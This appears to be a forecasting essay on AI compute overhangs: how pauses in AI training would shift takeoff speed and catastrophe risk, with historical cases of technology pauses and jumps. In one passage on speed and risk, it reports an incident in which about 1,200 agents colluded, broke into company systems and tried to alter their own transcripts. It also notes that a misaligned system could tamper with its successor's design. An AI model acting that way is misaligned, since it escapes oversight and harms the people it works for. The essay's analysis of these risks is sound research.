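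Forecasters at the AI Futures Project expect the delay to make almost no difference to when AI becomes dangerous. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days in their model, though Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. In the model, about 95% of the delay disappears, so progress almost fully returns to the old trend.

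Little of the delay remains in the end because only the pretraining run stops. Anthropic's researchers can keep experimenting on smaller models, and the run that starts in January can use whatever they discover before then. The chips that would have done the pretraining can run experiments in the meantime. The company can also improve its existing models through post-training, which teaches a pretrained model to reason, follow instructions and carry out tasks. Larsen and colleagues think it plausible that current pretrained models are good enough for post-training alone to produce an AI researcher better than any human. If so, a late pretraining run would hardly delay the most important step.

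Amodei takes the delay more seriously. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), he acknowledges that smaller-scale research will continue and make up some of the lost time, but by no means all of it. The two views may be compatible, since Anthropic's next model could come out several weeks late while the date at which AI can do research on its own barely moves. The forecast also assumes that other research carries on as usual. UA.News reports that Anthropic has moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety and security, and is moving more than 100 other employees, which might slow the company more than the missing training run. A reader of the announcement wondered whether Anthropic had just finished a round of pretraining and would have turned to post-training anyway, in which case even a delay of two or three days would be an overestimate.

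Restrictions on research itself cause longer delays in the same group's models. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research, as an experiment. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model to estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days, and a 60-day wait by 126. The delays accumulate because the wait applies to each new model, but they are still modest because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Larsen and Dean estimate that limiting capabilities research to 15% of a company's compute from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year, much longer than the other measures, because researchers would have far less compute for experiments.

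## How fast stored-up compute would be used, and whether speed adds risk

If chips and algorithms kept improving at today's rates during a three-year pause, developers would have about 1,500 times more effective compute by the end of it. The danger depends on how quickly they could turn that compute into more capable AI. Two analyses from 2026 suggest this could take anywhere from most of a year to less than a day, depending on how long the pause lasts and how much research speeds up with more chips.

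### How a pause shortens takeoff

The economist Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models a takeoff that begins when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when it outperforms top human experts at virtually all mental work. Gan assumes that this takes 18 months without a pause, a figure based on the AI Futures Project's judgment. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, arrive at a similar timescale. They calculate that fully automated AI research could make progress ten times faster within about a year and a half, if returns to research stay at their historical level and no other bottleneck appears.

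In Gan's model, compute doubles every six months whatever the developer does. Research speed rises with the square root of compute, so quadrupling the number of chips only doubles research speed. Better AI also speeds up research, which by the end of the takeoff runs ten times as fast on the same chips as it did at the start.

These assumptions lead to a simple formula for the effect of a pause. Getting from the start of the takeoff to the end requires a fixed amount of research, once one allows for the help that AI gives at each level. Research capacity doubles once a year because of the square root, which is a growth rate of g = 0.0578 a month. In t months, a developer therefore completes an amount of research proportional to e^(gt) − 1. Without a pause it finishes in 18 months, so the total it needs is e^(18g) − 1, or about 1.83. If it stops for d months at the start, it resumes e^(gd)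 times as fast and finishes after u more months, where

e^(gd) × (e^(gu) − 1) = e^(18g) − 1

Solving for u gives the length of the takeoff that remains after the pause:

u = (1/g) ln[1 + (e^(18g) − 1) e^(−gd)]

| Pause at the start | Takeoff after the pause | Delay to the end of the takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18 months | None |
| 6 months | 14.4 months | 2.4 months |
| 1 year | 11.2 months | 5.2 months |
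| 2 years | 6.5 months | 12.5 months |
| 3 years | 3.6 months | 21.6 months |
| 5 years | 1 month | 3.6 years |
| 10 years | Just under a day | 8.5 years |

Gan reports the delay of 5.2 months, and the other figures are calculated from the paper's parameters. Every pause makes the takeoff shorter but also makes it end later. A one-year pause shortens the takeoff by nearly seven months, mostly from its early part. The second half of the climb in capability takes 2.9 months without a pause, 2.1 months after a one-year pause, and 24 days after a three-year pause.

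The results for long pauses depend heavily on chips continuing to accumulate. Doubling every six months is fourfold growth a year, somewhat faster than the 3.3-fold growth of recent years. With 3.3-fold growth, a takeoff that would take 18 months without a pause would last 11.8 months after a one-year pause, 4.4 months after three years and a little over two days after ten. If the stock of chips did not grow during the pause, the takeoff would still last 18 months. The model also leaves out algorithms that researchers might discover during a pause, which would shorten the takeoff.

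Over short periods, changes in compute have only a small effect on takeoff speed because of the square root. A companion paper, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), calculates that halving a developer's research compute would lengthen the takeoff only from 18 to 22.1 months. It takes years of compounding to shrink the takeoff to weeks.

### The dry tinder calculation

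Forethought reached similarly alarming figures in its critique of Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal for a controlled takeoff. Under the plan, the United States and China would halt progress in AI software from about 2030 while continuing to add chips, which the critique's title calls "dry tinder". The plan includes safeguards against a breakdown, but Forethought asked how fast an intelligence explosion would go if they failed.

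The AI Futures Project expects compute to grow by about 0.7 orders of magnitude a year at first. Three years at that rate would make the stock about 100 times larger by 2033. One more year at that rate, followed by six at about 0.2 orders of magnitude a year, would make it about 100 times larger again by 2040. The project estimates each tenfold increase in compute makes the explosion about five times faster. The explosion would therefore be about 25 times faster in 2033 (5 × 5) and about 625 times faster in 2040 (5 × 5 × 5 × 5), which Forethought rounds to 600.

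A fivefold increase in speed for each tenfold increase in compute means that speed rises with compute to the power of 0.7, whereas Gan's square root is a power of 0.5. The table applies both exponents to an explosion that would have lasted a year.

| Growth in compute | Speed-up at fivefold per tenfold | Length of explosion | Speed-up with square root | Length of explosion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
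| 100 times | 25 | 15 days | 10 | 37 days |
| 10,000 times | 625 | 14 hours | 100 | 4 days |

The exponent makes a large difference, but growth in the compute stock matters at least as much. With Gan's milder exponent, takeoff after ten years would still take less than a day, because compute that doubles every six months grows a millionfold over the decade. Under Plan A it grows only ten-thousandfold.

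Forethought's figures also count all the world's chips, although a country that broke the deal could use only its own. The United States would hold 35% of the world's compute in 2040, down from about 80% before the deal, so its stock would have grown about 4,400-fold. If each tenfold increase in compute makes an intelligence explosion five times faster, an American one would be about 350 times faster instead of 625, which is still extremely fast.

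The figures are far higher than those in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, which simulated an explosion on a fixed stock of chips. It found that progress averaged over a year could easily be more than three times as fast as in recent years and might be more than ten times as fast. Forethought did not expect progress to be 30 times as fast without a major change in methods. If a larger stock of chips made such an explosion 25 times faster, three to ten years of progress would fit into about two weeks.

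### Steps that more chips cannot hurry

One reader of Forethought's essay objected that progress depends on more than compute. If the result of an attempt takes a week to arrive, developers have to wait that week to learn from it, however many chips they have. To fit a year of progress into a day, they would have to find ways around almost every such delay at once, with no time to test them.

Training runs are probably the longest of these delays, and Chan and colleagues note that they can take three months or more. Extra chips can shorten a run by sharing the work, but only up to a point, because each adjustment to a model starts from the result of the last. In Gan's model, only one three-month run would fit in the 3.6 months left after a three-year pause.

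By Amdahl's law, even a small share of such steps greatly limits the speed-up. The next table shows how long a one-year explosion would last if part of it could not speed up and the rest sped up by the factors above.

| Part of the year that cannot go faster | 10 times faster | 25 times | 100 times | 625 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37 days | 15 days | 4 days | 14 hours |
| 1% | 40 days | 18 days | 7 days | 4 days |
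| 10% | 69 days | 50 days | 40 days | 37 days |
| 25% | 119 days | 102 days | 94 days | 92 days |

If a tenth of the work cannot go faster, speeding up the rest 625 times instead of 25 times makes little difference, and the takeoff lasts more than a month either way. One unavoidable three-month training run would make it last at least three months. Such delays mainly protect against the most extreme outcomes and would do little to stop a takeoff from shrinking from 18 months to four.

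Developers may be able to get around the delays. They can improve the same model repeatedly after its main training run, as Chan and colleagues point out, and more efficient training can bring a model to a given level sooner. Nobody has direct evidence of how far either approach can go.

Researchers could also run some of the slow experiments during the pause. Plan A lets companies develop new algorithms as long as they publish them, while an international body decides which ones are too dangerous to use. According to Forethought, anyone who broke the deal could adopt the banned methods almost at once. They would still have to find out whether methods tested on small models work on large ones, but they would skip many of the experiments that would otherwise slow an intelligence explosion. A pause that also stopped research on algorithms would leave most of these delays in place.

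More chips also don't enable AI to do research tasks it cannot yet do. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), the speed of AI progress depends on whichever improves more slowly: the share of research tasks that AI can perform, or the amount of research it can do with a given amount of compute. More efficient AI and a larger stock of chips both act like a larger workforce, which helps until the remaining human tasks limit progress. The stock is therefore most dangerous once AI can do the whole job, which is roughly where Plan A would pause and where Gan's takeoff begins for software engineering.

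Estimates of such limits could easily understate how fast progress can be. A participant in an online discussion imagined Bob, the only AI researcher in a world with as much compute as ours. Bob thinks ten times more slowly than a typical employee of an AI company. He might assume that labor and compute are poor substitutes for each other, and conclude that even billions of superintelligences could make progress only about four times as fast as he does. But real AI companies already go far more than four times as fast as Bob would. The example is a good reason to doubt that a shortage of chips would put a hard limit on how fast a large workforce could make progress. It does not apply to experiments that researchers must do one after another, so the delays from those experiments remain the best reason to doubt an intelligence explosion that lasts a day.

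### Using up one overhang can enlarge another

Gan assumes that the research needed during takeoff is the same whatever happened beforehand. In the earlier paper *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research*, the research needed depends on how developers reached the starting point.

In this model, capability is the sum of three quantities on a logarithmic scale: money spent on training, computing per dollar, and software efficiency. Each has an overhang, a limited stock of improvements still available. Takeoff begins when the total reaches 36, equivalent to 10^36 FLOP. If money and better chips supply three more orders of magnitude than expected, software needs to supply three fewer, leaving those three to be found during takeoff. Because the threshold is fixed, developers cannot shrink all three overhangs at once.

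Software matters most because its overhang is the largest and the quickest to use up. New algorithms need no factories, and automated AI researchers can start looking for them as soon as those researchers exist. If software research pauses while chips keep improving, takeoff therefore starts with more software improvements left to find and more machines to search for them.

The author compared a baseline with a case in which developers used up the spending overhang three times as fast before takeoff. The peak pace of progress during takeoff rose from 24 to 52 orders of magnitude a year. Most of that increase came from the larger number of AI researchers that bigger training clusters could run. Without this effect, the peak rose only from 25.5 to 28.

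The model assumes that 100 times as many copies of an AI researcher do ten times as much research, which matches Gan's square root. But larger models cost more to run, so spending 100 times as much on training allows only ten times as many copies, which do only about three times as much research. If a pause held models at the same size, all the extra chips would go to extra copies. Stored-up chips would then speed up research by as much as Gan's square root implies, and the leftover software would make the takeoff faster still.

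The author warned that the absolute numbers were illustrative, that the model probably overstated the effect of running more copies, and that the exercise had taken 33 hours. A commenter added that the spending overhang doubles every couple of years as the world makes more AI chips. Spending heavily early on might use up an overhang that would otherwise have kept growing. The trade-off between hardware and software still holds despite these objections, but the figure of 52 is not very reliable.

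### A faster takeoff can be safer

Gan's scenario shows that whether a faster takeoff is more dangerous depends on where the danger comes from. The model includes both state risk, which builds up with time, and step risk, which comes with each advance. Gan assumes that step risk depends on how far capability rises, however long the rise takes, so a slower takeoff adds state risk and leaves step risk the same.

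Gan again uses a figure from the AI Futures Project, a 75% chance of catastrophe during takeoff if there is no pause, and splits the danger equally between the two kinds. This is higher than the other estimates Gan cites. A forecasting group put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI at 25% by 2100, and surveys of AI researchers had median answers of 5 to 10%.

To isolate the effect of extra compute, Gan assumes that safety research achieves nothing. The model tracks cumulative hazard, H, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H), so a 75% probability corresponds to an H of 1.386. A 12-month pause at the start adds 0.0282 to H because the first model stays in use for an extra year at a low risk of 0.00235 a month. The pause then subtracts 0.201 because the developer has more chips and moves through each later level faster. The probability of catastrophe falls by 4.72 percentage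 points, from 75% to about 70%.

Pausing while the model is weak lowers total risk here because three quarters of the danger lies in the second half of the climb in capability, where each month is far more dangerous. If the same pause began at month 12.8, the extra risk from keeping the current model in use would equal the risk saved afterwards, and starting any later would make catastrophe more likely. Starting at month 15.1, halfway up the capability scale, would add about 0.64 to H and save 0.24. With Gan's parameters, this would raise the probability of catastrophe from 75% to about 83%.

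The benefit is smaller under milder assumptions. With a 36-month takeoff, the early pause lowers the probability by 2.30 points, and a pause still helps if it starts before month 30. If the risk without a pause were 25% instead of 75%, the early pause would lower the probability by about 2.7 points.

A steady slowdown has the opposite effect when research achieves nothing. Cutting research to 7.7% of a developer's compute would stretch the takeoff to 30 months and raise the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because the developer would spend more time at every level, including the most dangerous ones. In this case, a pause followed by a rush is safer than slow and steady progress, which is the reverse of the usual overhang argument.

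The advantage of rushing disappears if safety research works, however, and few people think it achieves nothing. In Gan's main scenario, each month of ordinary safety research removes 8.3% of the danger from all later models. A year-long pause gives researchers 12 extra months before the first new milestone, but only 5.2 before the last one, because the developer catches up in between. Gan calculates that a pause devoted to safety research leaves a 15% chance of catastrophe if the developer then returns to its old pace. The chance is 20% if a similar pause starts six weeks later and the developer then uses its full normal share of the larger compute stock for research. On these figures, a pause lowers the chance of catastrophe by about 60 percentage points, and using up the overhang reduces that benefit by about five.

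Gan also tests whether it would be better to pause later, when researchers have stronger models to study. If the productivity of safety research triples over the course of the takeoff, the best time to pause is still the beginning. The answer also changes little if half of what researchers learn stops being useful as models improve. With both changes, the best time moves to month 9.2, and the pause lowers the probability by 47.9 points instead of 44.8. Knowledge gained early protects more models, so Gan's scenario favors an early pause more than Bostrom's does.

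### When danger rises faster than speed

The case for catching up quickly depends on Gan's assumption that step risk is proportional to speed. Gan says that if step risk rose more than proportionally, catching up after a pause could add risk. Gan credits this point to work by Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner on existential risk and economic growth.

Suppose the step risk in each month is proportional to speed raised to the power p. A developer moving at speed v crosses a given stretch of capability in a time proportional to 1/v, so the step risk for the whole stretch is proportional to v^(p − 1). Speed has no effect on this risk if p is 1, as in Gan's model, but doubling the speed doubles the risk if p is 2. The table shows Gan's scenario recalculated for both values, still assuming that nothing is learned during a pause and that the risk without a pause is 75%.

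| Pause at the start | Takeoff afterwards | Chance of catastrophe if p = 1 | Chance of catastrophe if p = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18 months | 75% | 75% |
| 1 year | 11.2 months | 70% | 78% |
| 3 years | 3.6 months | 62% | 95% |
| 10 years | Just under a day | 62% | Nearly 100% |

For a one-year pause, the break-even value of p is about 1.6, and even above that the harm is modest. For longer pauses, the result depends almost entirely on p. When p is 1, the step risk would remain even in an instant takeoff and would alone give a 50% chance of catastrophe. A ten-year pause would also add a decade of state risk from the model already in use. When p is 2, a three-year pause in which researchers learn nothing does great harm.

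One reason to think that p exceeds 1 is that people take time to find and correct faults. Suppose each advance might introduce a fault, and the damage from a fault is proportional to how much more capable the system becomes before anyone finds it. If finding a fault always takes a month, a developer that moves twice as fast introduces twice as many faults a month on average, and the system's capability grows twice as much before each one is found. The danger each month is then four times as great, so p = 2.

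Chan and colleagues describe several ways speed could add risk. Society's defenses may not keep up with the threats. AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, for example, but a virus spreads by itself, while someone has to manufacture a vaccine and give it to each person. As people do less of the research, they may also lose the chance and the skill to spot problems, and a misaligned system could tamper with the design of its successor. In the Hugging Face incident, roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents meant to work separately coordinated through a makeshift message board, broke into the company's systems and tried to alter their own transcripts. In a takeoff lasting a few weeks, systems several generations stronger might already be running while investigators were still working out what had happened in an incident like this.

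Other effects would tend to make p smaller. AI could speed up safety research along with everything else, and in computer security both attackers and defenders could act at machine speed. Chan and colleagues add that AI might become superhuman in a few fields long before it is superhuman in general, which would give people more time to respond.

The exponent may also vary with speed. Shortening a takeoff from 18 months to four could be very harmful, because it would remove most of the time in which companies and governments can still react. Shortening it from two weeks to a day would probably matter much less, since people could do little in either case. The backfire model was presented with a similar caveat, that a slower takeoff is worth little if it is still far too fast. So the gap between 25 times and 625 times in the dry tinder calculation may matter less than it appears. Going from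 a takeoff of a year or more to one of a few weeks matters more, and in Gan's model a pause of about five years would be needed to cause that change.

### Less time to respond to a rival

Speed is also dangerous when several developers could use the stored chips. Forethought points out that more companies and countries would have enough compute and software for a fast intelligence explosion as the 2030s went on. If one project could reach superintelligence in a week, each of the others would be tempted to go first for fear of being overpowered. A pause could therefore become less stable because people expected a race when it ended.

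Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, estimates how quickly this pressure could build. In one example, a country six months behind the leader would need 12 months to catch up if the leader stopped. At first, 81% of the country's progress comes from copying the leader, which helps less as the gap closes, and the rest comes from its own research. Its compute keeps growing during an agreed pause, so its own research could go faster if it secretly resumed. After a 24-month pause, it could catch up in 5.74 months, although the gap in capability would be no smaller.

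The other country would then have less time to discover the cheating and respond, so it would have to spend more on monitoring to deter cheating. In Gan's example, monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth to the countries once the response time falls below 6.89 months. That happens 18.9 months into the pause, and Plan A's pause would last five years. Gan assumes the payoffs behind this date, and a rival that relied more on its own research would catch up sooner. A rival six months behind but with as much compute as the leader would need only 4.4 months to catch up, even at the start of the pause.

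## Historical pauses and jumps in technology

The estimates of how fast AI would advance after a pause come from models with assumed parameters. They can be checked roughly against the history of other technologies that stalled for years while the things they depended on kept improving. If accumulated inputs usually lead to a burst of progress, some of those technologies should have advanced unusually fast once the obstacle was gone.

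Jeffrey Heninger, a researcher at AI Impacts, looked for such surges in 2023 and found no good example. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* describes the search. Heninger took several hundred graphs from the Performance Curve Database, whose 135 entries mostly record a product's average cost and the quantity made, and from 21 case studies that mostly track record performances. He looked for steady growth, then a pause, then rapid growth back to the old trend. Where a graph had that shape, he asked whether something outside the field had caused the pause and whether better inputs had driven the recovery. He also checked technologies that governments had banned and later allowed again.

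### The near misses

| Case | Cause of the pause | Did the key input keep improving? | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land speed records, 1939–1963 | Imposed by the Second World War | Yes, especially jet engines | Two years of very fast gains, then another pause |
| Optical cables | Natural | The cable design itself was the obstacle | Fast growth back to the old trend |
| Particle accelerators | Natural | The accelerator design itself was the obstacle | Faster growth with each new design |
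| Alcohol in the United States, 1920–1933 | Imposed by Prohibition | Yes, industrial methods in general | People drank less than before the ban |
| Recombinant DNA experiments, 1974–1975 | Imposed by scientists themselves | Too short a halt for much to change | Research resumed under strict guidelines |
| Nuclear power costs, from the late 1960s | Imposed by safety rules | Probably, along with industry in general | The rules stayed and costs did not come back down |

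The land speed record is the only one of these cases with both an imposed pause and faster growth afterwards. The war stopped record attempts in 1939, but engineers kept improving engines and developed jets for military aircraft. The record rose slightly in 1947 and then changed little until 1963, five years after the Boeing 707 entered service and made jet engines widely available to private buyers. Over the next two years, jet cars raised the record from about 400 miles an hour to about 600, nearly back to the trend of the 1920s and 1930s.

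Most of this delay came after the war, when the engines existed but racers could not easily buy them. AI developers would not face this wait, because they already own or rent their chips. Heninger adds that even the most expensive record cars cost only millions or tens of millions of dollars. If land speed had mattered more, somebody might have paid for a jet car in the 1950s, and progress would have been smoother.

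Progress in optical cables and particle accelerators stalled for technical reasons. Engineers rate a cable by how much data it carries multiplied by how far, and this figure grew through successive generations of cable designs. Most new generations needed one major change, but the fourth needed three at once, so it came late and then brought unusually rapid growth. Accelerators improved in similar waves, as the gains from each design shrank until physicists invented another.

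The fourth-generation cable became possible only once engineers had all of its parts, which is one of the conditions for a sudden breakthrough after a plateau. Yet it only brought cables back to their old trend. AI Impacts tested both technologies for jumps above the trend and found fairly smooth progress in each.

The bans provide less evidence. American industry improved considerably during Prohibition, and other countries kept making alcohol at scale, so a rebound was possible. But Heninger could not find comparable figures for the cost of alcohol before and after the ban, and lower consumption afterward may only mean that people had lost the habit. The DNA halt was never fully reversed. The National Academy of Sciences called for it in 1974, and a year later a conference at Asilomar in California replaced it with guidelines that still prohibited some kinds of experiment. Regulators have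 relaxed some of these guidelines, but the rules remain stricter than before 1974.

Heninger uses nuclear power to show that people do not expect overhangs in technologies other than AI. Reactors got steadily cheaper in the 1960s, until stricter safety rules reversed the trend. Extending the 1963–1966 trend to the present implies that lifting the rules should suddenly make reactors about a million times cheaper, but advocates of nuclear power hope for a tenfold fall. Heninger admits that nobody should extend a three-year trend that far. Since no government has lifted the rules, the case is evidence only about what people expect.

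A reader of Heninger's study suggested a better candidate, the naval treaties between the world wars. The Washington Naval Conference of 1921–22 largely stopped the building of new battleships, and the restrictions lapsed in 1936. Aircraft improved greatly during those years. Between the start of the Second World War and 1945, the United States went from seven large aircraft carriers to more than thirty. By the reader's count, its carrier strength grew about eightfold, with small carriers given less weight.

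Heninger found something like an overhang in total naval tonnage for the United States and perhaps Italy, but not for any other great power. He did not trust the figures, which were wrong by a factor of ten in places. A naval historian in the discussion objected that the United States built so many carriers because it was at war, and would not have built them in a peaceful world even without treaties. So the surge was not a return to an earlier trend. Still, an AI treaty could collapse in the same way. The rivalry that ended the naval limits also led governments to fund the use of every improvement made while the limits were in force. The signatories had been testing the limits for years. Britain found a loophole, Italy understated the weight of its ships, and Japan eventually left.

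### How much the failed search proves

The null result of Heninger's search of several hundred graphs is weaker evidence against overhangs than it sounds, because most of the graphs do not contain an imposed pause. Fewer still contain one in which the main input kept improving and the restriction then ended completely. Land speed records are the one clear case that meets all these conditions, and they did show catch-up growth. The search is therefore good evidence that the conditions for an overhang rarely occur together, but it provides little evidence about what happens when they do.

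One reason Heninger gives for the rarity of jumps after a pause is that temporary bans tend to last. The coalition that won the ban still exists when it is due to expire, while the industry that opposed it has lost money and influence. He cites a study of American state referendums that narrowly passed or failed. The chance that a policy was still in force fell to about 40% over a few decades and then stayed there. This supports his claim more for short bans than for long ones, because a thirty-year halt would have to last through the same decades in which most of these policies lapsed.

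He also thinks that bans destroy the excitement young industries depend on, and that an industry buys less of a technology's inputs while the technology is paused. He concludes that an AI overhang is plausible and would be bad, but that progress would more likely resume at its old rate or more slowly.

### Jumps above the trend

Byrnes and Yudkowsky fear a breakthrough that would carry AI far above its trend, whereas catch-up growth only returns a technology to where it would have been. AI Impacts has studied jumps above trend. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) covered about 37 technological trends. The researchers extended each trend forward and estimated how many years of ordinary progress a new invention had delivered at once. Ten events clearly delivered more than a hundred years of progress, and another five clearly delivered between ten and a hundred years. A further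 48 looked like jumps, but their trends were too irregular for the researchers to be sure.

The ten were the Pyramid of Djoser, the giant steamship *Great Eastern*, the first two working transatlantic telegraph cables, the first non-stop transatlantic flight, the George Washington Bridge, the Paris Gun of the First World War, nuclear weapons, the intercontinental missile and a ceramic that conducts electricity without resistance at an unusually high temperature.

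Nuclear weapons are the most dramatic jump. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from half as powerful as the same weight of TNT to twice as powerful. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. Grace suggests several possible reasons. Nuclear weapons used a new source of energy, a chain reaction needs a minimum amount of material to work, and the project cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars. Also, by the time scientists understood that such a weapon was possible, it was already worth a huge effort to build one. This last reason resembles an overhang, since the money and industrial capacity were available before the idea. However, the jump depends on the measure. As far as Grace could tell, nuclear weapons were not clearly a cheaper way to produce an explosion.

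According to Heninger, a jump is more likely to follow accelerating growth than to follow a pause. Grace found a related pattern: progress changed speed sharply in 15 of the trends, and in 14 of those at least one change coincided with a jump. The jump often began a period of faster progress. For example, after decades of slow gains below about 30 kelvin, the record temperature for superconductors passed 90 kelvin in 1987 and reached about 125 by the following year. On this evidence, a first jump in AI would be a warning that more rapid progress may follow.

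A few of the ten jumps, however, did draw on something that had built up beforehand. The *Daily Mail* had offered a prize for a flight across the Atlantic but suspended it during the First World War, while airplanes continued to improve. In 1919, soon after the war ended, John Alcock and Arthur Brown made the crossing in a modified bomber, about four times as fast as the fastest ocean liner. This case is closer to the overhang argument than most of Heninger's, although there was no earlier record for transatlantic flight to catch up with.

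Most of that jump came from years of improvement in airplanes that could not yet cross the Atlantic. The Wright brothers' airplane of 1903 flew at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the speed of the fastest liners a few years later. If it could have crossed the ocean, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend. Airplanes got faster every year, but this did not affect the Atlantic record until one could fly some 1,600 miles without landing, and then 16 years of improvement counted at once. Steady progress on a quantity that few people are watching can therefore produce sudden results. Intercontinental missiles produced a jump in the same way, and Grace thinks anyone tracking the speed of rockets could have predicted it.

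The Paris Gun shows how capability can build up unused when there is little interest in it. The gun fired shells about 25 miles into the air, when the previous record was about one mile. Grace suspects that such a gun had been possible for some time but was not worth building until Germany wanted to frighten the people of Paris. The gap Jones saw in 2020 between GPT-3's cost and the budgets of large companies was similar.

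Nearly a third of the trends in AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* contained at least one of the largest jumps. This doesn't show that a third of all technologies do, because the researchers started with inventions that they or others already suspected of being discontinuous, such as Eli Whitney's cotton gin. *A prior for technological discontinuities*, an independent count, found big jumps in 12 of 50 technologies. Its rough estimate was that four would pass AI Impacts' strict test, and it adds that even this might be too high.

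Grace's annual rate is more useful for a forecast. An average trend had about a 0.1% chance of a very large jump in any year, or about 2% over two decades. AI Impacts considered arguments that human-level AI should be an exception, and found them unconvincing but did not rule them out. Those arguments matter more than the 2%, since anyone who expects a jump in AI bases that on something particular about AI.

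### Neural networks, chess and the human brain

AI has already had one breakthrough that used hardware built for something else. By 1986, researchers knew the standard way to train neural networks, and by the 1990s such networks could read handwritten digits, but for years most of the field preferred other methods. Meanwhile, graphics chips grew much more powerful because people wanted better video games. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton trained a network called AlexNet on two gaming cards in less than a week. It won a contest in recognizing objects in photographs with an error rate of about 15%, compared with 26% for the next best entry. Within a few years, most of the field had switched to neural networks.

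AlexNet is the best example of an overhang in the history of AI, and it was a mild one. Grace found that it was only a few years ahead of the earlier trend in the ImageNet contest, though that trend was very short. Weaker versions had also appeared first, as Christiano would expect. Other groups had been training networks on graphics chips since about 2009 and had won smaller contests. AlexNet also used only a tiny part of the hardware available. The industry took another decade to build up to the training runs behind ChatGPT, and had to invent better networks to get there.

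In chess, the hardware was ready before the software. IBM's Deep Blue needed a special-purpose supercomputer to beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. In 2020 a LessWrong user restricted a strong modern program to the computing power of older machines and estimated that it would have played at champion level on a 1994 desktop computer. By this standard, an overhang existed for years, but chess software improved gradually, so the overhang never caused a surge. According to Grace, progress in computer chess was so smooth that a single program four years ahead of the trend in 2008 stands out. A large gap between what hardware could do and what it does is therefore not enough by itself to suggest that a jump is near.

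The evolution of the human brain has no such gradual record, so each side can interpret it in its own way. Yudkowsky relies on how small a change separates us from chimpanzees. The archaeological evidence looks even more like an overhang. People with bodies and brains much like ours have existed for perhaps 300,000 years, but they began farming only about 12,000 years ago. If the brain is the hardware, it existed for more than 95% of that time before farming, cities and science appeared.

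Critics of the analogy repeat Christiano's point that evolution was not selecting for engineering, and they also doubt that the brain itself made the difference. They argue that people pulled ahead through culture, as each generation added to what the last had learned, and that this accumulation was slow until populations grew large enough. Language models learn from the written record of that culture, so they have already absorbed much of what people took so long to learn. This weakens the analogy as a forecast for language models, but less so for the kind of AI Byrnes expects, which would have to learn everything for itself.

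### The speed-up of 2026

Progress in AI sped up sharply in 2026, and the clearest evidence is a record of pretraining loss that OpenAI published in November. A pretrained model assigns a probability to each token that might come next in a text. Its loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it assigned to the token that actually came next, so a lower loss means better predictions. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki reports a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, measured on OpenAI's own code. These losses correspond to probabilities of roughly 37% and 40% for the right token. A 2026 model with a loss of 0.76 gave it roughly 47%.

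*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, METR's analysis of this record by Cotra and Denain (2026), fitted two straight lines to the loss of the models OpenAI had trained since GPT-3.5. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. In nine months it fell by as much as it would have in more than five years at the old rate. By Grace's measure, that put OpenAI between four and five years ahead of its trend by November. This is a large change in speed but not a jump on the scale of those on Grace's list, where even the moderate cases gained ten years. OpenAI also made the gain over a series of models.

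A series of mathematical results followed in the autumn. OpenAI had been giving its models unsolved problems for more than a year, and Pachocki writes that groundbreaking results began when the company upgraded to the model with a loss of about 0.76. According to *AI #196*, a weekly news digest, Anthropic's Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis with the mathematician Levent Alpoge, and Google's models also produced results. The first version of the Riemann proof was 17.4 million lines long in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. Claude has since cut it to 76,000 lines.

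To anyone counting only solved problems, this looked like an abrupt change after a year of little progress. But it seems closer to the Atlantic flight than to a breakthrough after a plateau, because AI had been getting better at mathematics throughout. In 2025, models from OpenAI and Google reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, but famous open problems were beyond AI's range until 2026. The link to pretraining loss is less certain. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, a commentary on Pachocki's essay, accepts that the two improved together but doubts that this shows one caused the other, since nearly everything in AI improves over time.

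### Was there a quiet period first?

Pretraining went through a pause. The same commentary points out that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Many people noticed at the time. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes headlines in late 2024 declaring that bigger training runs no longer brought worthwhile gains, and the disappointment with the very large GPT-4.5 in February 2025.

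AI capabilities improved without a pause. Reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that rewards a model for good answers, does not change the pretraining loss. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, makes this point in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), where he also publishes Anthropic's own loss curve. The figures below are Kaplan's, as reported by the Chinese technology news site IT之家 in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. The score is Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks.

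| Model | Released | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | December 2024 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 0.902 | 149 |

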